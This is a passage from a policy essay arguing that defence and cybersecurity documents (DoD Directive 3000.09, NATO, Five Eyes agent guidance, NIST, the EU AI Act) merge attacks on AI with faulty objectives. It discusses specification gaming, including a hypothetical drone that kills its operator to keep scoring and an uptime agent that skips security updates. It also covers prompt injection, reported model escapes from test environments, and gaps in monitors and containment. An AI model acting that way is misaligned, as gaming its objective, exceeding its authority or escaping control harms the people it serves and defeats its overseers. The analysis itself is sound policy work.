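A similar problem affects the tests. Developers of weapons with AI have to "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements". Validation should include checking whether the requirements are right, but this wording defines robustness by those requirements, so a tester can comply through verification alone. If the requirements specified how many missile sites the drone should destroy while an enemy jams its signals, the drone might pass easily.

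### What the directive would catch

Several other provisions make the merging less serious than the glossary suggests. The most important defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition depends on the outcome, so the operator's death would count whether the cause was an intruder, a coding error or the scoring rule.

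Under the last part of the definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Officials who read this part have to consider everything that could make a weapon hit the wrong target, including a faulty objective, which is not on the list of causes. Some faulty objectives wouldn't cause unintended engagements. An air-defence system that lost points for every interceptor it fired might hold its fire and let a missile through. To catch this fault, reviewers would have to notice that the system was not meeting its mission objectives.

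One criterion nearly requires officials to check that the stated objective matches the intended goal. Before formal development begins, they must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, "consistent with commander and operator intent", and the criterion mentions the logic by which the weapon selects targets. An official who asked how Hamilton's drone earned points could find the flaw at this stage. But when a weapon learns from a reward, the developers may not settle the reward until after formal development has begun. The later criteria for fielding include a legal review and an assessment of performance under realistic conditions, but they have no equivalent item.

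Realistic testing could also reveal the drone's flaw. The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" and tests against adversaries who adapt. But testers who concentrate on clever adversaries might give the drone an operator who approves every strike. An obedient drone and one that would kill its operator would then both score 100. The flaw appears only if the operator refuses some strikes and the simulation allows the drone to act against the operator.

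If the flaw is discovered, the directive provides a suitable way to repair it, because developers must show before fielding that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A related testing rule is less helpful because it concerns reprogramming "on new input data". New data can teach a drone to recognise an unfamiliar missile site, but if the scoring rule stays the same, destroying the tower would still raise its score.

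The document also keeps the two dangers apart in places. Its instructions for monitoring weapons after changes to their design or surroundings call for confidence that a system will "avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties". Grouping these two tasks in one sentence is harmless, since a test team would have to plan for both. The omission in the glossary matters more, because people who want to know what can go wrong are likely to look there first, and because no provision explicitly requires anyone to compare the finished weapon's scoring rule with what commanders want.

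### Two attempts at revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Any edition issued under the order would replace the 2023 wording.

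That month, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a hasty update if it accelerated fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). He described the existing procedures as making sure that weapons function "as expected and intended", where the glossary uses "or" instead of "and". His concern about testing is especially relevant to faulty objectives, because a developer can prepare for jamming, which is on the list of causes, but an unlisted flaw in the scoring rule may stay hidden until a test reveals it.

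Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the secretary a year from enactment to revise the directive and related policies. It would extend them to AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about the use of force, including systems for planning operations and developing targets. This matters for specification failures because a system that only ranks targets can also pursue a bad objective, with a human carrying out its suggestions.

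The section lists eight elements that the new policies must contain. They include criteria for sorting systems by autonomy and consequence, requirements for operators to intervene and override, testing in proportion to risk, and procedures for rapid fielding after changes to software, models, data or operational context. None of the eight mentions an attack or a faulty objective by name, and none requires a new definition of failure, so the secretary could satisfy them all without changing the glossary.

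Section 1512 of the same draft is less neutral. It would create a framework for putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It specifies adversarial testing and supply-chain checks under the heading of security, but it doesn't name a check on whether a model pursues what its users want. That check would have to come under "technical assessments" or the department's existing test rules. The omission is mild, but the short deadline could make it worse.

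The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would instead write much of the existing policy into law. It would codify the directive's review process and have the department's operational test office ensure that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That phrase is almost unchanged from the directive. The budget request for the same year would cut the test office's funds by two-thirds. More usefully, the Senate text would require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. These could help investigators tell whether a drone hit the wrong target because someone deceived it or because its objective favoured the strike. A proposed repository of incidents would track unintended behaviour as well as system failures.

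None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). A Senate vote to limit debate on taking up the Senate's own bill had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against. On 9 December, Idan Kweller reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA* that the compromise between the two chambers was not yet public. The House committee amended its drafts before the floor vote, so the wording of Section 1513 may have changed, and negotiators could still drop the section.

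Much of the public argument is about how to define "autonomous weapon" rather than "failure". Tan (2026) discusses the lack of agreement on this definition in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. A wider definition would bring more systems under review but would not change what reviewers look for.

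### "Robust" as the common word

American defence documents often use "robust" where the directive's glossary uses "failure". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, helped establish this habit. Its final report, published in March 2021, recommended more federal research on AI security and robustness as a way to justify confidence in AI systems. Pairing security with robustness made sense at the time, but research on attacks and unfamiliar conditions could improve many systems without addressing what those systems should pursue.

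Directive 3000.09 refers readers to the department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 for the meaning of "robust AI". Under the directive, developers should use robust AI so that a weapon is resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This covers distribution shift and attacks but not faulty objectives. Resilience can make faulty objectives more dangerous, since a resilient drone will keep pursuing the wrong objective through jamming and bad weather.

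The problem fits better under one of the Pathway's six tenets, which concerns the validation of requirements and should keep AI capabilities in line with operational needs. A team applying this tenet would ask whether commanders want to maximise the number of destroyed missile sites. However, the directive cites the Pathway specifically on robust AI, and its other references to the Pathway are mostly general ones about consistency with it. An engineer who looks up only the term she needs may never reach the tenet on requirements.

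Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis in January 2026 with three memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors, describes them as an agenda for AI at "wartime speed". In the strategy memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means the match between what a system pursues and what people want it to pursue. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he separated faulty objectives from attacks more plainly than the directive does, and then accepted the risk of faulty objectives in order to move faster.

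Hegseth also told the department to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the company. That dispute is about what customers may do with a model that works properly. Neither a better objective nor a stronger defence against intruders would have resolved it, but it is easily confused with faulty objectives and attacks because all three are discussed under "safeguards".

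### British and NATO principles

The British Ministry of Defence separates the two failures more clearly. Its November 2024 policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to be reliable, robust and secure. Another principle requires the people responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended harms. A project team has to answer for each principle, so it can't use its cybersecurity measures to show that it has dealt with unintended harm.

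The reliability principle, though, again assumes that a system's design matches what was intended. The ministry explains that a reliable system fulfils its "intended design and deployment criteria" and performs as expected. The American glossary at least uses separate words for intention and design, so a reader can distinguish them. The phrase "intended design" merges the two, which leaves only the question of whether the system matches its design. The uptime agent does, so it counts as reliable, and any objection to it has to rest on the principle on harm.

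NATO divides failure between two principles, reliability and governability, much as the US defence department does in the ethical principles reproduced in Directive 3000.09. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept six principles of responsible use from 2021. Under reliability, allies test the safety, security and robustness of an AI application within well-defined uses. Under governability, they make sure that people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The American reliability principle has "effectiveness" in place of "robustness", and the governability principle is nearly identical.

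The governability principle fits a specification failure well, because it doesn't depend on an attacker, a malfunction or a departure from the design. But it concerns control once something has gone wrong. It requires an off switch and someone who notices when to use it, and Hamilton's imaginary drone defeated its off switch by destroying the tower. Checking the objective beforehand would fall under reliability, for which NATO calls for testing of safety, security and robustness within the defined use. A well-defined use, such as "destroy missile sites in this area", can still omit the operator's final authority.

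## Civilian strategies and cybersecurity frameworks

Directive 3000.09 does not list wrong objectives, but civilian cybersecurity guidance has begun to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the source of the uptime example, explicitly names specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies released it on 30 April 2026.

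### An insider in the wrong chapter

The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Behaviour risks are ways agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". Three of the four headings in this class cover risks that can arise without an attacker: misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour and unforeseen capabilities. The fourth, on malicious exploitation, covers prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial examples.

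This grouping is fairly harmless because the headings are separate, but the scenario that introduces all four is a problem. In it, a company has an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch on every machine and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Its objective, installing patches, was sound, and the company needs an access check to prevent this.

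A reader who remembers the scenario better than the headings could easily conclude that behaviour risks are about who may give an agent orders. The other four scenarios don't correct that impression. In two, a malicious actor takes over a tool or component. Another starts with a small flaw in how agents hand tasks to one another and ends with an agent choosing a tool that is either malicious or badly configured. In the last, several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can work out which one caused it. No scenario shows an agent doing damage by pursuing the objective its operators gave it, and the uptime agent gets only one sentence.

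The NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies, made the opposite choice in its press release, where the summary of behaviour risks lists goal misalignment, specification gaming, deception and emergent capabilities, but not attacks.

"Rogue agents" causes a similar confusion. In the guidance it means compromised agents, and the listed causes include supply chain tampering, stolen credentials and faked identities. Many people would take the phrase to mean agents that turn against their owners without outside help. Six months later Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, used it for agents that nobody had instructed to misbehave. He was reporting on a document that two of the same six agencies helped write. A company with a response plan for "rogue agents" should therefore check which kind its plan describes.

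Early in the guidance, the agencies explain that an agent has measurable goals that it takes from its user's directions, and they give the example "minimise downtime for this server". Five pages later, they use maximising uptime as an example of an objective that leads an agent to disable security updates. The two objectives are the same. The agencies probably didn't notice, which illustrates how a faulty objective looks like an ordinary one until someone considers that security updates can require reboots.

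### Counting the recommendations

The four main chapters of advice, on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, contain 108 bulleted recommendations. The count below puts each bullet in one column by its wording:

- "Attack" means that the bullet is about keeping out, detecting or recovering from hostile people, including their false identities, planted text and doctored components.
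- "Objective" means that it is about the goal an agent has, or about the gaming of that goal.
- "Both" means that it restricts, tests, records or reverses an agent's behaviour whatever the cause. General management advice and doubtful cases also go here.
- "Neither" means that it deals only with factual mistakes or technical breakdowns.

| Chapter | Attack | Objective | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
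| Designing | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Developing | 8 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 34 |
| Deploying | 3 | 1 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| Operating | 7 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 37 |
| All four | 23 | 3 | 78 | 4 | 108 |

The count leaves out 14 bullets on future risks, which include advice to use systems-theoretic analysis, and 18 appendix bullets on what an organisation should have in place before adopting agents.

Another reader would classify some of the bullets differently. Four in the "both" column are close to being about objectives: keeping an agent's planning within authorised objectives, checking that the system has understood what the user intends, red teaming for loopholes and unintended behaviour, and flagging agents whose actions don't match their stated intentions. Moving all four would raise the objective column to seven, still less than a third of the attack column. The counts also don't measure importance, since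 one well-chosen objective could prevent more harm than ten kinds of log. Some advice, such as writing tool descriptions in neutral language, appears more than once.

The large middle column counts in the guidance's favour, because an organisation that followed those 78 recommendations would limit the damage from either failure.

Several of these measures would still help less with the uptime agent than they seem to. The agencies recommend detecting anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines. A rule that raises an alarm when a critical update is a week overdue would catch the agent, but a baseline drawn from the agent's own record would not, since the agent has never behaved any other way. Reverting to "known-good agent behaviours" has the same weakness when the objective was wrong from the start. Requiring human approval for high-impact actions may not help either, because the agent does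 its damage by skipping updates, and an update it never attempts is never submitted for approval.

### Three bullets about objectives

The best of the three tells vendors and operators to specify clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. "Maximise uptime" was already clear, but it had no constraint. If the operators had added "and never leave a security update waiting for more than seven days", the agent would have had to patch. This advice addresses the source of the failure, but it works only as far as the operators can foresee what the agent might do. An agent could label updates "not applicable" without breaking any rule they had thought to write.

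Under the recommendation on goal drift, operators would compare an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications" before it acts. This is useful when an agent's objectives change during a long job. But in version A the active objective and the approved one are identical, so the comparison finds nothing. It might work in version B if the line planted in the ticket registers as a change of objective. A measure that seems to be about faulty objectives may therefore do more against attacks. A neighbouring recommendation, counted under "attack", is to use cryptographic checks on task definitions. Those checks would protect the instruction "maximise uptime" from tampering just as well as they would protect a better one.

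Only one of the 108 mentions specification gaming by name: "Use reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming". The agencies add that developers should include security constraints alongside performance goals.

Reward modelling can reveal gaming if the people who compare an agent's results see the state of the servers as well as the uptime chart. If they see only the chart, the reward model will learn to score the uptime agent highly. Even a good reward model becomes a less reliable guide under heavy optimisation, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

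The flaws that adversarial testing reveals depend on the adversary the tester has in mind. A tester who asks how an agent could get a high uptime score while doing something we'd hate will soon think of skipping updates, but no number of hostile tickets will reveal that flaw. The agencies introduce these recommendations as a way to expose models to "instances of security abuse", which points testers towards hostile tickets. Up to this point, the recommendation is close to substitution.

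The added words about security constraints partly fix it, because they change the objective, as version A requires. But the agencies address this chapter mainly to developers and vendors. The server company's own operators wrote the uptime instruction after buying the agent, so no developer could have tested it. In the chapters for operators, the agencies tell them to write constrained objectives and watch for drift, but never tell them to test an objective for gaming before relying on it.

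### Specification gaming as a security risk

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks into three classes. The first is adversarial attacks during training or use, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The second is models with deliberately placed backdoors. The third is "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still poses a threat, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

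This division is clearer than the six agencies', because the third class cannot be confused with an attack. However, behaviour falls into that class only if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects. Information is confidential if only authorised people can read it, has integrity if nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it, and is available if people can access it when they need it.

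The uptime agent easily passes this test. It maintains availability but weakens the other two properties, because an intruder could exploit flaws that the missing updates would have fixed to read or alter the company's data.

Many other specification failures don't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The robot that breaks the vase harms no information, and neither did the two Amazon sellers whose textbook price kept rising. An agent that screens job applicants might learn to prefer people who resemble past employees while keeping every file private, accurate and accessible. In Hamilton's imaginary drone scenario, destroying the communication tower threatens availability, but killing the operator threatens none of the three.

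The restriction sorts failures by their consequences, so two agents with the same fault can receive different treatment. Suppose a company scores two support agents on how few complaints they leave open. One marks complaints as solved without reading them, and the other deletes them. Only the second has clearly destroyed information, but the fix for both is to stop scoring them on the number of open complaints.

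NIST can reasonably limit a request about security to security, and it doesn't claim to cover every way an agent can go wrong. Its announcement four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, describes the third class as actions that "harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This wording makes it clearer that no attacker is needed, but is less specific about what is harmed.

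The more practical weakness is that the questions, which cover five topics from threats to deployment environments, never mention objectives or specification gaming. The only example of a model-level control is making the model more robust to prompt injection. A respondent could answer every question without addressing the third class.

Some respondents did return to it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described an agent with misaligned objectives as a "synthetic insider threat". Such an agent already has legitimate access, so perimeter defences don't stop it, and it can gather data and influence through steps that are each permitted. The comparison describes the danger in terms that security teams already use. It fits a scheming agent better than the uptime agent, which hides nothing and would report its perfect score.

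The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called the security framing "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. It proposed recognising behavioural safety as a separate security domain, which would further widen the meaning of "security".

Another response, *Agent Security RFI*, observed that agents, unlike traditional software, "cannot be fully specified", because their behaviour comes from learned parameters rather than explicit code. Specifying a program, in this sense, means describing what it will do. The uptime agent would still have the wrong objective even if its behaviour were completely described.

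Most respondents were not mainly concerned with these objections. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who held it. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) also found wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need to be adapted.

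### Control incidents

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It draws the sharpest distinction of any of these documents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI, and the NIST centre has changed its name to match.) The NSA and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had also put their names to the April guidance on agents.

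The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the actions. According to a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed, so they would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

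Another footnote compares this with the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system. One can lead to the other, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But the agencies write that the two are "not coextensive", and they mention agents that move machinery or money without authorisation. The definition of a control incident is thus no longer restricted to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

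Events seem to have forced the change. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Terms designed for outside attackers describe these cases poorly, because the attacker was the model being tested.

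A control incident is still not the same thing as a specification failure. Version B is clearly not a control incident, since the planted ticket counts as an instruction. Version A is harder to classify. The operators told the agent to maximise uptime and never told it to skip updates, so the skipping was uninstructed. But it was a control incident only if it also compromised a policy. The definition includes implicit policies that set the intended scope of the task, and most companies would say that patching was implied. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block did the wrong thing without breaking any policy or evading oversight, so the definition doesn't cover it.

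The recommended practices also focus mostly on limiting what agents can do. The closest the agencies come to advice on the objective is telling organisations to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. Most of the other technical controls concern access, networks, isolation and shutting agents down. The only practice in the recovery stage is titled "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". Stronger containment is sensible after an escape, but it would leave a faulty objective in place.

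NIST's other recent work focuses more on attackers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. On 9 November, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to their 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is open for comment until 18 December. A NIST bulletin (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, so it seems to cover only attacks, as the 2025 edition did.

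NIST's website also hosts slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. The slides return to sorting by intent. The intentional column contains backdoors, data poisoning and several other attacks, while the unintentional column contains data drift, discrimination, opaqueness, user error and "unauthorized decisions". An incident team would probably classify the uptime agent's behaviour as "unauthorized decisions", although the operators had authorised the objective that produced those decisions.

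NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, instead lists the qualities of a trustworthy system. One is "secure and resilient," which groups attacks with unexpected changes in a system's surroundings. Another is "valid and reliable." The uptime agent would fail on validity if the evaluator considered its intended use and not only the written requirement. The framework therefore separates attacks from faulty objectives but never contrasts them.

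### Two paragraphs of Article 15

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, so its wording matters more than that of voluntary guidance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers robustness in paragraph 4 and cybersecurity in paragraph 5.

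Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within it or in its environment. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5 uses a narrower idea of cybersecurity than the EU uses elsewhere. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any event or circumstance that could harm a system or its users, a definition that includes accidents.

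The two paragraphs separate attacks from other failures more clearly than most of the American documents do, but neither has an obvious place for a faulty objective. It could count as an "error" within the system under paragraph 4, but the remedies suggested there are technical redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. These work well when a part breaks, but if the server company ran a second uptime agent as a backup, that agent would skip the updates too. Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This requirement is closer to the problem, because such a loop can turn a small mistake in what a system learns into a large one, but it doesn't cover other systems.

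Paragraph 5 of Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws" as things to guard against. Because the paragraph is about unauthorised third parties, "model flaws" more naturally means flaws that such people could exploit, but the term could also cover an objective that rewards the wrong behaviour. A supplier could therefore argue either way about whether the uptime objective comes under Article 15.

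The supplier would find more guidance in Article 9, which requires a risk management process for the foreseeable risks of a system used for its intended purpose. One such risk is that an employer's screening tool will reward resemblance to past staff. The omission in Article 15 therefore matters little if the same people read both articles, but it becomes serious if a company gives Article 15 to its engineers and Article 9 to its lawyers, because the engineers are the ones who could change the objective.

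*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's definition of robustness and the provisions around it are "insufficiently specified", and that it is unclear how much detail the coming technical standards will add.

Commentators interpret robustness under the EU AI Act differently. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and it covers other kinds of robustness elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts drifting data, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions under one requirement of "technical robustness and safety". The law addresses attacks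 in a separate paragraph, but people who turn it into checklists may group them with other failures.

The checklists can also be demanding without testing whether a system has the right objective. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for checking a recruitment system against the Act. Its cybersecurity questions alone cover the indicators a provider used, the thresholds it set, the limitations that remain and the measures' effects on other requirements. A provider could answer these questions very well even if its tool ranked applicants by the wrong standard. High accuracy would make the problem worse, because the tool would apply that standard more consistently.

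### National strategies and an international report

The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, sets out thirteen voluntary principles, most of which concern threats, supply chains, access and updates. A cybersecurity code can leave faulty objectives to others without misleading anyone, but this one merges two other problems, data drift and data poisoning. Its principle on monitoring lists both as examples of what can cause the unexpected behaviour that operators should look for in their logs over time. Both can produce the same fall in performance, but an operator needs fresh data to correct drift and an investigation to deal with poisoning. An agent with a faulty objective might show no fall in performance.

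The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closer to addressing faulty objectives. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Interpretability and control could both help with a system that pursues the wrong goal. But the programme narrows the "robustness" in the section's title to "adversarial robustness". The plan also has a separate section on secure-by-design AI, which discusses protection against malicious inputs, but it has no separate section on faulty objectives.

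China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, the word that Zhao wanted to split because it means both safety and security. The framework sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself, from its application or from its wider effects on society. The first category can include both weaknesses that attackers exploit and defects that cause harm without an attacker. The new version also gives more prominence to the danger that people lose control of AI, which can arise from a faulty objective. Singling out this danger partly offsets the ambiguity of *anquan*.

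Governments also sponsored the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malicious use" mostly refers to people using working models to do harm, such as a criminal writing fraudulent emails, rather than to attacks on AI systems. Attacks like prompt injection come up largely where the report discusses safeguards. Faulty objectives belong under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That label is slightly unfortunate, because the uptime agent does exactly what its operators told it to do, but readers would at least not assume that an attacker was involved.

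The table compares the civilian documents by how they treat attacks and faulty objectives. Words in quotation marks are the documents' own.

| Document | Form of merging | Operative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Grouping; one recommendation close to substitution | "Use reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming" |
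| Request on AI agents, NIST | Grouping; omits faulty objectives that leave information security intact | "a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity" |
| Practices for control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA | None, though faulty objectives count only when agents break policies | "not directed to take the action by its operator or any adversarial source" |
| AI Risk Management Framework | None; groups attacks with unexpected changes | "secure and resilient", separate from "valid and reliable" |
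| Taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues | None; covers attacks only and declares it | "Attacks and Mitigations" |
| EU AI Act, text from the European Commission | Mild omission in Article 15; Article 9 can fill it | "errors, faults or inconsistencies"; "attempts by unauthorised third parties" |
| UK code for the cyber security of AI | None; groups attacks with distribution shift | Data drift and data poisoning as causes of unexpected behaviour |
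| US AI Action Plan | Grouping | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness in one programme |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Grouping, partly through the language | *Anquan*, for both safety and security |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None; attacks on AI systems have no category of their own | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks |

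## Why the two are merged

The drafters of these documents could have kept attacks and faulty objectives separate. English has separate words for safety and security, and NIST's staff mention specification gaming by name. Five explanations seem plausible, and more than one may be right: language, professional habit, the agencies that do the writing, the widening meaning of "AI safety", and politics. Most of the evidence is circumstantial because drafters rarely explain their choice of words.

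### One word for two ideas

English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary by an American advocacy group. English speakers usually use "safety" for faults in the thing itself, as in aircraft safety, and "security" for protection against attack, as in airport security. The Chinese *anquan*, the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* each cover both. French has two words, but their meanings switch between industries. *Sûreté* means protection against attack in aviation and protection against accidents in nuclear power.

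This may help explain the wording of China's governance framework, but it explains little about documents drafted in English. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement to share research between the British AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute. Two English-speaking governments had chosen different words for institutes that do similar work. The EU's AI Act fits the linguistic explanation even less well. It has equal legal force in 24 languages, several of which have only one word for safety and security, yet Article 15 covers attacks in a separate paragraph. The drafters did this by describing the attacker ("unauthorised third parties"), which is possible in any language.

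A drafter who uses "safety" and "security" correctly can still overlook faulty objectives. "Safety" also covers software bugs and the update tool that printed "staged", so a safety chapter may never mention what the system is supposed to pursue.

The term "robustness" causes a different confusion. Its two technical senses cover accidents and attacks, and neither includes an error in the objective, but a reader who learns that the term covers both could easily assume that it covers everything. Specifying which sense is meant doesn't help much. For example, the US AI Action Plan specifies "adversarial robustness", which is precise but still leaves out faulty objectives.

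*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the same vocabulary but does better. It arranges its chapter on development by the stages of engineering: defining the system's purpose, building the system, then checking that it works as specified. This order requires writers to address the system's purpose, whereas a chapter arranged by threats can omit it.

### What developers and lawyers saw

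Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out an early version of their taxonomy on security and machine-learning teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. They "frequently observed" that software developers and lawyers matched machine-learning failures to traditional software attacks, such as data exfiltration (stealing data), so they tried to point out throughout the document how the two differ.

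They didn't entirely avoid the habit themselves. In outlining the document, they promise "a brief definition of the attack" for both intentional and unintentional failures. One of their unintentional failures is called "natural adversarial examples", although no adversary is involved.

Microsoft then built the taxonomy into its existing security work. Machine-learning engineers can now consult a threat model before deployment, and Microsoft uses a "bug bar" to rate machine-learning vulnerabilities alongside ordinary software ones, so incident responders can follow similar playbooks. Six of the seventeen failures in the taxonomy need no attacker, but Microsoft gave engineers all seventeen alongside tools designed for attacks.

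The observation about readers is suggestive, but Siva Kumar and colleagues give no numbers and don't specify which failures people misread. In model inversion, an attacker recovers private training data by querying a model, so a lawyer who compares it to data theft is nearly right. The same comparison would be badly wrong for reward hacking. If most of the comparisons involved attacks like model inversion, we can learn little from the study about faulty objectives. The study also dates from 2019, when far fewer developers had watched an agent game its instructions.

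Some specialists have the opposite habit. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the team that studies autonomous systems borrows two methods from nuclear power and aviation. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. System-theoretic process analysis looks for ways in which the controls on a system could permit harm even if every part works. People trained in these methods would probably notice the uptime objective sooner than a missing access check. If habit explains why policy documents merge the two problems, a document's gaps should depend on who drafted it.

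### Agencies with frameworks to extend

Cybersecurity agencies wrote much of the guidance on AI agents, and they already had frameworks, staff and readers. Adding AI to an existing framework is quicker than creating a new one, and companies that already comply with the existing framework tend to prefer this approach.

NIST's request for information in January 2026 shows how this preference can reinforce itself. NIST particularly invited responses from developers, deployers and "computer security researchers". It asked which cybersecurity guidelines were most relevant to agents, and listed that question among the nine that respondents short of time should answer first. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments, and the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. A request addressed to safety engineers might have produced a different result. But NIST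 also asked where cybersecurity practices might be inappropriate for agents, and Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats.

NIST could have taken a broader scope. The law it cites as its authority covers research on the "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks" of AI systems, which allows it to address failures that don't threaten anyone's information.

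### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

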